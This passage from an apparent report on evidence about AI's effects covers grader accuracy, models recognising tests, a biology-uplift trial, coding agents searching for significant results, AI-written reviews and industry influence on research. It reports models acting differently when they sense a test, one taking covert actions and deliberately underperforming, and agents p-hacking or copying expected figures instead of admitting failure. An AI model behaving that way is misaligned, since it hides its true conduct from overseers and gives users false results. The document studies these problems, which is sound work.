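Estimating specificity precisely enough takes many human labels. If people identify 200 harmless transcripts and the grader has wrongly flagged two of them, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 96.4% to 99.9%. Even if the sensitivity were known exactly, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 5%. With 2,000 harmless transcripts and 20 false alarms, the range for the true rate would narrow to 2.5% to 4.0%.

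Checking only the flagged transcripts shows how many are false alarms, but not how many harmful transcripts the grader missed. In the 99% example, the grader passed 9,700 transcripts, of which 136 were harmful. A random check of 200 of those 9,700 would find only about three harmful ones, so researchers may need a larger sample or a good way of finding likely misses. It is easier to add harmful transcripts written to test the grader, but these may be more blatant than real ones and make the grader look better at catching harm than it is.

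Spot checks also help with problems the formula can't fix. Someone who reads a whole transcript may notice that the simulated user behaved implausibly, that a tool returned nonsense, or that the model did something harmful that the rubric has no category for.

Two models need separate corrections, just as two groups in a study do. If one model writes in a more alarming style, the grader might pass 97.5% of its harmless transcripts and 99% of the other's. If the grader then flagged 3% of each model's transcripts, the true rates would be 0.9% for the more alarming model and 3.4% for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small bias left after correction can reverse their ranking.

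### When the model recognises the test

Even a perfect grader would measure only how a model behaves in the test. If the model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested (test awareness), the measured rate of bad behaviour will be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

The measured rate is an average of the two:

measured rate = share recognised × rate when recognised + share unrecognised × rate when unrecognised

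Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 32% of the tests, the measured rate is 3.0%. If a later version has the same two rates but recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 1.6%. The developer could report that misbehaviour had almost halved, even though users would encounter as much of it as before.

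The best recent figures on how often models recognize tests come from Anthropic's November report. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic got them. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed the audit transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

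The 43% leaves out cases where the model recognised a test but did nothing differently, so it may have recognised a larger share. But the scores come from a judge model, which can raise false alarms like any other grader. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't use the 43% to adjust the audit's other results.

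To test whether noticing a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers can alter the model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same. Comparing transcripts in which the model noticed the test with those in which it didn't would not settle this, because the most artificial scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise and the most likely to prompt misbehaviour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes such an experiment in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The model acted covertly more often when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. The effect was clear but partial, and Hobbhahn isn't sure why. One possibility is that deleting the written reasoning doesn't remove all of the model's awareness of the test.

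Awareness of being tested probably makes some models look safer than they are, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo's test of Meta's Muse Spark. Apollo had never seen a model mention so often that it was being tested. Muse Spark named Apollo in its reasoning and still took covert actions. It also deliberately underperformed on some tests, which would make it look less capable than it is.

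Running more sessions or using better graders won't remove this error. Records of ordinary use are a useful check because they contain no test for the model to recognise. But they may include few of the rare, high-stakes situations that developers most want to know about, and a model usually has to read these records too.

### A trial with human participants

Researchers can answer some safety questions by watching what people can do with a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of biology tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The trial therefore measured how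 much AI helps people who already have search engines and videos.

Laboratory instruments and DNA sequencing, not an AI model, measured the main outcome, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The researchers blocked AI tools on the comparison group's devices and network. Four of the 76 later said they had occasionally used AI anyway, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

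Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial does not rule out a large effect in either direction. If the success rate without AI is taken to be 6.6%, the true rate with AI could plausibly have been anything from about 1.6% to 17%.

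The main reason is that so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. By pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

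During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to find it less helpful. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Surveying only the participants without AI would have exaggerated the models' value.

The trial doesn't settle what current models can do. It ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Four in ten participants who had AI never showed it a photograph of their work, which more experienced users might do routinely. The trial used models without their usual safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain the small effect. But it did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues caution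 against treating the result as a worst case.

Evidence on newer models relies more on judgement. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders thought reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These participants were experts doing research and computer analysis, so the results are weak evidence about novices in a laboratory. They are also guesses about work that nobody did, like the estimates of time saved in office work.

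Repeating the novice trial with current models would give a better answer, but the trial would have to be much larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The results could also soon be out of date, because eight weeks of laboratory work is almost as long as the gap between Anthropic's last two Mythos models.

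## When AI does the analysis, the writing and the peer review

Once researchers have their measurements, AI agents can now do much of the work of analysing them, writing a paper and getting it past reviewers. This makes some old faults much easier to commit, such as running several analyses and reporting only the best.

### Do agents search for significant results?

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so a sound test of an effect that doesn't exist should come out significant one time in 20. That rate no longer holds if the analyst chooses which test to report after seeing the results of several. Doing this to get a significant result is called p-hacking.

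*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. For comparison, someone who ran 15 unrelated tests and reported the best would find something significant 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Reaching 88% would take about 41 tests.

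Asking for a compelling finding invites this behaviour, so a neutral request would probably give lower rates. The agents were also less consistent on real data. With data from a well-known minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis throughout. In another test, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search and still picked its analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's own account of its work is therefore weak evidence that it was careful. Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem, because earlier results had already influenced which tests they ran.

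Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of what it found. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct its p-values. They rerun the agent on random parts of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis:

selection multiplier = share of favourable reruns that choose the analysis ÷ share of all reruns that choose it

One way to correct a reported p-value is to rerun the AI agent on parts of the data. A rerun is favourable if the reported analysis gives a low p-value on that part. The correction takes the rate at which the agent chooses that analysis in favourable reruns, divides it by the rate in all reruns, and multiplies the reported p-value by the result. If the rates are 60% and 25%, the multiplier is 2.4, and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.072, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the method brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%.

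The method can't correct for the person giving the instructions. If someone dislikes the first answer and rewords the question, they add a second layer of selection that nobody can rerun. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes this problem with an agent that analyses A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Some people asked the agent whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, or whether there was a valid reason to drop a particular date. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing unfavourable days. The team that runs the agent now audits completed sessions for such requests. A company's claim that an AI feature raised sales or output is hard to judge without knowing how many time periods and measures the company looked at.

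Agents also make ordinary mistakes. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme data points but ran a linear regression anyway, and those points produced a highly significant association. A rank-based test, which extreme values hardly affect, found no significant association.

### How much do the answers vary?

Even analysts who don't search for a particular result can disagree, because most datasets allow several reasonable analyses. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude agents independently test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a large American share fund. One question was how fast trading volume had changed. The middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. If a fund's price rises, dollar volume grows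 faster than share volume, so both groups could be right about slightly different questions.

Opus and Sonnet agents each consistently favoured certain measures. A researcher who uses only one model adopts its choices of measure, perhaps without realising there was a choice to make. Written feedback from AI reviewers hardly narrowed the spread of estimates. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed it a lot, but largely because they copied what they saw. If a paper reports that ten agents agreed, their agreement is weaker evidence if they could see each other's work.

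Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested how much instructions change the conclusions AI agents reach. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, one of which came from METR's early-2025 trial of AI and programming. Some agents received sceptical instructions, and others were told to find the strongest possible support for the hypothesis. On the METR data, where the hypothesis was that AI had made developers slower, the share of agents that found support differed by 66 percentage points between the two extremes. On a dataset about television news and political views, the difference was 34 points. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

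This means that someone with METR's data and a coding agent could produce a reanalysis to support either side of the argument, though it isn't evidence against METR's published estimate. Removing the runs that an AI auditor judged invalid narrowed the gaps but didn't close them.

Researchers disagree on whether a stated belief is enough to sway an agent. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Agents with opposing beliefs still tended to report opposing results on immigration, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and welfare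 attitudes.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) studied the same immigration question and got a different result. Giving agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. But explicitly telling agents to look for supporting results raised the share of runs in which Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. A reader of those reports would have to check the tables to avoid being badly misled by the conclusions.

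The two experiments probably produced different results because of what the agents had to submit. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two camps had nearly identical results in the first round and diverged as they decided what to try next. In the other experiment, Claude Code submitted an average of 53 models per run, so it had less opportunity to select a preferred one. That experiment also used newer AI models, so better training may have contributed to the difference.

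Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run many analyses. Among the human analyses of the immigration data, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had chosen at random among reasonable analyses. But Gao and Xiao found that agents try a narrower range of methods than people do, so a sound but unusual human analysis could get a low m-value and look like cherry-picking.

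### Extracting data from other studies

To combine studies in a meta-analysis, researchers first have to copy details from each paper into a table, including the averages and standard deviations that determine the effect sizes. Jansen, Liebenow and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction by generative artificial intelligence*, compared eight models with human coders on 186 kinds of detail, or variables, from 2,179 psychology studies. The models took less than an hour in total to do what would take a person more than 6,500 hours, according to Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, a commentary on the study. Their accuracy varied widely:

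| Accuracy compared with human coders | Share of variables |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable on every measure | 20% |
| Acceptable on some measures but not others | 46% |
| Acceptable on every measure | 15% |
| High | 8% |
| Excellent | 12% |

The models did better on a study's context than on the numbers that go into an effect size, where mistakes matter most in a meta-analysis. A model could, for example, copy a standard error in place of a standard deviation. In the tutoring example near the start, the standard deviation was 4.64 points, so with 25 people in a group the standard error would be about 0.93. Dividing the 3.8-point gap by 0.93 would turn an effect size of 0.82 into 4.1. A careful researcher would notice a figure that large but could easily miss smaller errors.

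Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) found in *What level of automation is "good enough"?* that models mostly extracted data correctly but often left out key information. If the missing results are mainly null findings that a paper mentions in passing, the pooled effect will be too high.

Jansen and colleagues suggest calling in a second human coder only when the first disagrees with most of the models. Macnamara points out that nobody has tested this. If the first coder also rewrites the prompts until the models give sensible answers, those answers may end up matching that coder's views, and the second coder will rarely be called in. People also tend to trust automated answers over better human ones, so a researcher who checks AI-extracted data may catch fewer errors than one who reads the paper first.

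Judging the quality of studies is harder still. Macnamara cites a test in which three models assessed studies that followed groups of people over time. On some questions, such as whether the researchers had kept track of their participants, the models' best accuracy was above 90%. On whether the groups had been treated the same apart from the thing being studied, their accuracy was only 67% to 70%. Ben Williamson describes unequal treatment of this kind in education research, where students with ChatGPT often had different teaching as well. An automated review of that research could easily include many studies that it should exclude.

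### AI-written papers and invented references

Estimates of how common AI writing is depend on how much AI involvement counts. The estimate that 89% of recent biomedical papers contain AI-assisted text includes papers where a chatbot polished a few sentences. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) uses a stricter measure. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, analysed about 19,000 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. It classed 61% as mostly human-written and found that 9% contained more than 50% AI text. The true share with that much AI text was probably a little higher, because the conference had already rejected and removed some fully AI-written papers.

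Nobody appears to have measured how much AI writing there is in research on AI's effects specifically. Measurements from AI conferences are a reasonable guide to safety research, much of which appears there, but a poor guide to research in economics or education.

The evidence on invented references is better. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large audits. One, published in *The Lancet*, found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The other, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that about 147,000 non-existent references appeared in four large paper archives in 2025.

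Both audits found that fabricated references are increasing quickly, but their totals differ widely. The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 in just over three years of biomedical papers, while the other estimated about 36 times as many in 2025 alone, in archives that also cover other fields. The *Lancet* figure includes only references identified as fake, so it is best treated as a minimum, while the other is a statistical estimate of the total. This difference in method may explain much of the gap.

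Reviewers at AI conferences miss many fabricated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of the total, contained fabricated references that three to five expert reviewers per paper had missed. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with such references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

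The closest figures for education come from research on teaching computing. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a major conference in that field and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, spread over seven publications. The researchers checked 464 suspicious references from several conferences and journals by hand and confirmed 30 as invented. They were deliberately cautious, so some of the others may also be fake, but a suspicious reference needs to be looked up before anyone is accused.

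An invented reference shows that nobody checked the source, which should make readers more careful about the rest of the paper. It doesn't change a trial's effect size, but it can distort a forecast that takes a number from the source, such as a time saving. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* also found that the genuine references in affected papers leaned more towards productive and influential researchers than those in similar papers did. A literature review that relies on a chatbot may therefore give too little weight to less famous studies, even if every reference is real.

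### How many reviews does AI write?

Pangram also analysed the more than 70,000 peer reviews of the ICLR submissions. It classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in over half.

Pangram has an interest in finding a problem that its software can detect. But when it tested the software on reviews from 2022, nearly all of which must predate ChatGPT, the software flagged none as fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited. At that rate, 75,000 human-written reviews would produce seven or eight false alarms, far too few to account for a fifth of the total.

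However, the 2022 reviews contain almost no AI-edited text, so they can't show how well the software distinguishes reviews that a chatbot wrote from reviews that a person wrote and a chatbot polished. Some of the 21% may therefore be polished reviews. ICLR allowed polishing but said that having AI write an entire review could breach its code of ethics.

Academics without a product to sell have found similar levels. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained their own detector on reviews from 2021 and on reviews written by a DeepSeek model. At ICLR, it flagged 0.1% of reviews in 2022, none in 2023, 7% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. At the journal *Nature Communications*, the share rose from zero in 2022 to 12% in 2025. Their ICLR figures end a year before Pangram's, so they aren't an exact confirmation. The detector was also trained on only one model's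 writing, so it may miss reviews written by others. But if it were simply mistaking dull human prose for AI prose, it would have flagged many reviews in 2022 as well.

ICLR responded by using detection software only to choose which papers and reviews needed a closer look. Senior reviewers had to find concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references, before the conference took action. Penalties included rejecting careless reviewers' own papers. This seems a sensible use of detectors, since even an accurate one can't show whether a review is wrong.

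Pangram found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Emi takes this as a sign that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. That is plausible, but reviewers who leave the work to AI may be less engaged and more lenient anyway. Comparing AI and human reviews of the same papers would only partly solve this problem, because the reviewers would still differ. According to the blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, earlier analyses suggested that AI-generated reviews were harsher. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain and may change with the model and the prompt.

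Some reviews were clearly bad. The same post describes a reviewer who complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because the chatbot couldn't read the figures. In another case, the authors withdrew a promising paper after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram's software classified as fully AI-generated. Pangram also found that papers with more AI text received lower scores. Models often prefer their own output, but evidently not strongly enough to make AI-written papers do well at this conference.

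### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Editors ask several people to review a paper so that if one reviewer makes a mistake, the other reviews can reveal it. This works less well if the reviewers make the same mistakes, which is more likely if they all consult similar chatbots.

Suppose each reviewer's score differs from the paper's true merit by an error of the same typical size, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of r. Averaging the scores of k reviewers is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

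effective number of reviewers = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If four reviewers' errors correlate at 0.6, the effective number is 4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 1.4. Adding more reviewers barely helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r:

| Correlation between errors | 4 reviewers | 10 reviewers | Most that any number can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
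| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula covers only errors that vary from paper to paper, not a constant bias such as AI reviewers scoring every paper one point too high.

At ICLR, each paper had about four reviews. If the fully AI-generated reviews were spread at random, roughly 61% of papers would have had at least one and 20% at least two. With a correlation of 0.77, two AI reviews provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

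The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, whereas those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting may exaggerate the problem, because some events surprise everyone. If two good forecasters each give an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, they make the same error without sharing any misconception. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

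Tests with fixed answers avoid that difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went against the correct answer, perhaps partly because weaker models had as many votes as stronger ones.

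Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to nearly every question that both got wrong, despite having no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. So although better models make fewer errors, a second model may catch a smaller share of them.

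None of these tests used peer reviews, so we don't know how correlated AI reviewers' mistakes are. Combining models can still help when their mistakes differ. In Jansen and colleagues' study, groups of models extracted data more accurately than single models. But an editor who wants an independent second opinion would do better to add someone who works differently, such as a person who reruns the code, than another chatbot that reads the same PDF.

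### AI as an error-finder

AI can also find problems that human reviewers miss or have no time to look for. As with model graders, its value depends on how many real problems it catches and how much sound work it wrongly flags.

Reviewers often can't judge an analysis from the finished report alone. Miao and colleagues asked an AI reviewer and people with doctoral-level statistical training to look for major errors in summaries of the agents' analyses. The AI reviewer passed 86% of all 160 analyses. People also checked 40 of these, and the majority passed 78% of them. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 70% of those 40. People didn't agree closely with each other either, so some of the disagreement reflects difficult judgements. Neither the AI nor the people could see that the agents had picked one analysis out of 100, because the summaries didn't include this.

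An auditor that sees the whole process does better. Bertran and colleagues gave their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 57% of the runs whose instructions pushed hardest for a supportive result and passed the other 43%. It also rejected 23% of the runs with neutral instructions, but some neutral runs contained real errors, such as invented results, so this is not a false-alarm rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four analysts, and it rejected its own runs least often. This may be because those runs were the best or because it favoured them.

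AI is better at checking whether a paper's code and data produce the published numbers. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the original files from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Claude Code reproduced or correctly handled 93.4% of them, and OpenAI's Codex 62.1%. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and both agents recognised this in all ten cases.

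The agents became less reliable as checkers when they could also read the published paper. Claude Code then recognised only 63% of the impossible tasks, and Codex 90%. When they missed one, they tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it.

These rates show what could happen if the agents checked 1,000 published results, of which 100 were impossible to reproduce. The table counts any failure to match a reproducible result as a false alarm:

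| Agent | Could it read the paper? | Problems caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | 100 | 62 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 63 | 36 |
| Codex | No | 100 | 357 |
| Codex | Yes | 90 | 322 |

Claude Code raises fewer false alarms when it can see the paper, but this may be partly because it copies the paper's answers. A journal that wants an independent check should therefore withhold the paper until the agent has finished. The figures for problems caught are uncertain because they come from only ten tasks. The best agents available in late 2026 are newer than both agents tested and probably make fewer mistakes.

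A successful reproduction shows that the code and data give the published result, but it doesn't show that the result is true, because the data could be invented. If Toner-Rodgers had posted invented data on scientists along with working code, an agent running the code would have obtained the same 44% rise in discoveries.

Gao and Xiao tested whether published conclusions hold under other reasonable analyses. One AI agent listed the choices the researchers could have made, a second removed the invalid ones, a third ran analyses using the rest and a fourth checked the work. Gao and Xiao applied this method to ten papers from a leading management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars each. The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten, but in seven, the main result kept both its direction and its significance in at most 30% of the analyses the agents considered valid. The direction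 of the effect was usually more stable than its significance. Five papers described a result as robust when their own data didn't support that.

If the agents are right, that would be a lot of checking for the price. But an agent decided which analyses were valid and which significance test to use, and more conclusions fail under a stricter test. In three papers, it rejected an option the original researchers used for their main result. Gao and Xiao withheld the papers' names to protect the authors' reputations, so outside experts can't check how many of the agents' objections are false alarms.

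## Who paid for the study and who could withhold it

Gao and Xiao withheld the names of ten papers to protect their authors. A company that sells AI can withhold much more, including the data, the results and the fact that it ran a study.

Someone has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, such as money, tends to influence their judgement about a primary one, such as whether a result is true. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of trials in hand surgery, uses this definition and counts personal and professional opinions as secondary interests, along with grants and shares. A researcher can have a conflict of interest and still do honest work, because the term describes their position rather than their conduct.

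AI companies choose research questions, control data, shape study designs and decide what to publish. An interested party can affect the evidence in any of these ways.

### Choosing the question

In June 2026 OpenAI launched its Economic Research Exchange, which pays outside economists to study AI's effects. OpenAI (2026) offers each project $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and selects proposals partly by their relevance to its own priority questions. Some of those questions, such as job displacement and market concentration, could produce findings that reflect badly on the company. But applicants must also explain how data on the use of OpenAI's tools would help, which favours questions that such data can answer. It would be harder to make that case for a study of translators who lost work to AI without ever using it.

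OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) describes a second programme, which offers $5 million for research on teenagers. OpenAI says it will judge whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, favourable to AI providers or not. It also says it may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT.

Choices like these can bias a field even if no one distorts a result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how companies fund scientists whose sincere interests already suit them. The funded scientists publish more and win promotion, and their view of the subject spreads. Their research can be real, and even important, while drawing attention away from the company's product.

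The best measurements of industry ties come from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's topic, since companies may have chosen researchers who already preferred to study users.

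Nobody seems to have mapped research on AI's effects in the same way, but company funding has become more common in AI research generally. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry-funded share of papers at ten leading AI conferences rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020.

### Controlling the data

The fullest records of how people use AI belong to the companies that sell it. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three of their studies. Anthropic analysed about a million conversations with Claude, OpenAI about a million with ChatGPT, and Microsoft 200,000 with Copilot. Anthropic and OpenAI used their own models to sort the conversations by type of work, and Microsoft used a model from OpenAI, its partner. Anthropic's categories differed from the other two companies', so readers can't easily check its report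 against theirs. Anthropic's estimates of time saved are also hard to check, because outsiders can't read the conversations behind them.

Companies have good reason to keep conversations private, because people tell chatbots about their health, employers and marriages. OpenAI gives approved usage data to researchers in the Exchange under a non-disclosure agreement, but says it will never share the conversations. If those data include categories that a model assigned, an outside economist can check the arithmetic but not whether the model sorted the conversations correctly.

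In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo describes an attempt to study AI use without relying on the companies for data. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere built the AI Observatory from 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 people had agreed to share. The conversations involved 52 models, including ones from competing companies, a range that no company's own report covers. But the collection is tiny compared with a million conversations, it ends in 2025, and people who agree to share their chats probably ask about different things than people who refuse.

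*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, describes three ways to make usage data available: users can donate their conversations, and companies can publish transparency reports or share data directly with researchers. Only donation lets someone other than the company choose which data to release, and the users who make that choice are an unrepresentative group.

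### Shaping the design

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, ran controlled studies of its coding assistant, Copilot. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) calls the studies' methods rigorous but warns readers to take the funding into account. It gives the same warning about productivity estimates from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI.

A company that tests its AI assistant in a laboratory can expect to measure a larger benefit than one that tests it in an office, even if both studies are rigorous. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity. The average standardised mean difference was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure was distinguishable from zero. Laboratory tasks tend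 to be short and self-contained, whereas programmers at work have to work with old code and other people.

In education, companies are also designing the tests that measure learning. In the post that NEPC republished, Ben Williamson writes that OpenAI has built a "measurement suite" to assess what students learn with ChatGPT's Study Mode. Google is running randomised trials of its AI tutors in Sierra Leone as well as the UK. Williamson fears that technology companies will become the main source of trusted evidence because so much academic research on AI in education is poor.

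A company's own test may measure exactly what its product teaches. The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, explains that gains on such tests often don't appear on the reading or maths tests that all students take. OpenAI's suite may not have this problem, but a school should ask for results on an ordinary exam too.

Eedi, Google's partner in the UK tutoring trial, describes a better arrangement in its account of an earlier two-year trial of its maths platform. Eedi registered the outcomes in advance, had an outside team analyse them and promised to publish whatever they showed. There was no clear difference from the comparison schools after six months. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations after 12 months, 0.46 after 18 and around 0.3 after 24. If Eedi had been free to choose when to stop, it could have stopped at 18 months and reported an effect about 50% larger than the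 final one. It could also have made the platform look better by comparing it with no software, but the comparison schools used whatever they liked, including rival platforms.

### Deciding what to publish

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), the economics researcher Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September, frustrated by limits on what his team could publish. WIRED's sources said that his farewell message described a tension between doing rigorous research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", and that at least one other team member had also left.

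Much of WIRED's account relies on unnamed sources, but WIRED saw the message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff after Cunningham left. Kwon wrote that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but was also the leading actor putting AI into the world and had to take responsibility for the outcomes. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

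Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control. It also quotes Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, who said when he left in 2024 that OpenAI's prominence made it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. Fortune (2024) describes an earlier dispute, in which chief executive Sam Altman criticised board member Helen Toner for co-writing a safety paper that was implicitly critical of the company.

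Several people have complained about OpenAI's control over publication, two of them under their own names or in messages to colleagues. However, neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a particular result that OpenAI held back. The dispute is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers felt pressure, but readers can't use it to judge how far any published number is from the truth.

OpenAI has since published on job losses. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations by how AI may affect them, and one group is at risk of automation. *Work at the Frontier*, its November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that demand for freelancers is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. These reports show that the subject isn't forbidden, but not whether OpenAI withheld less convenient studies.

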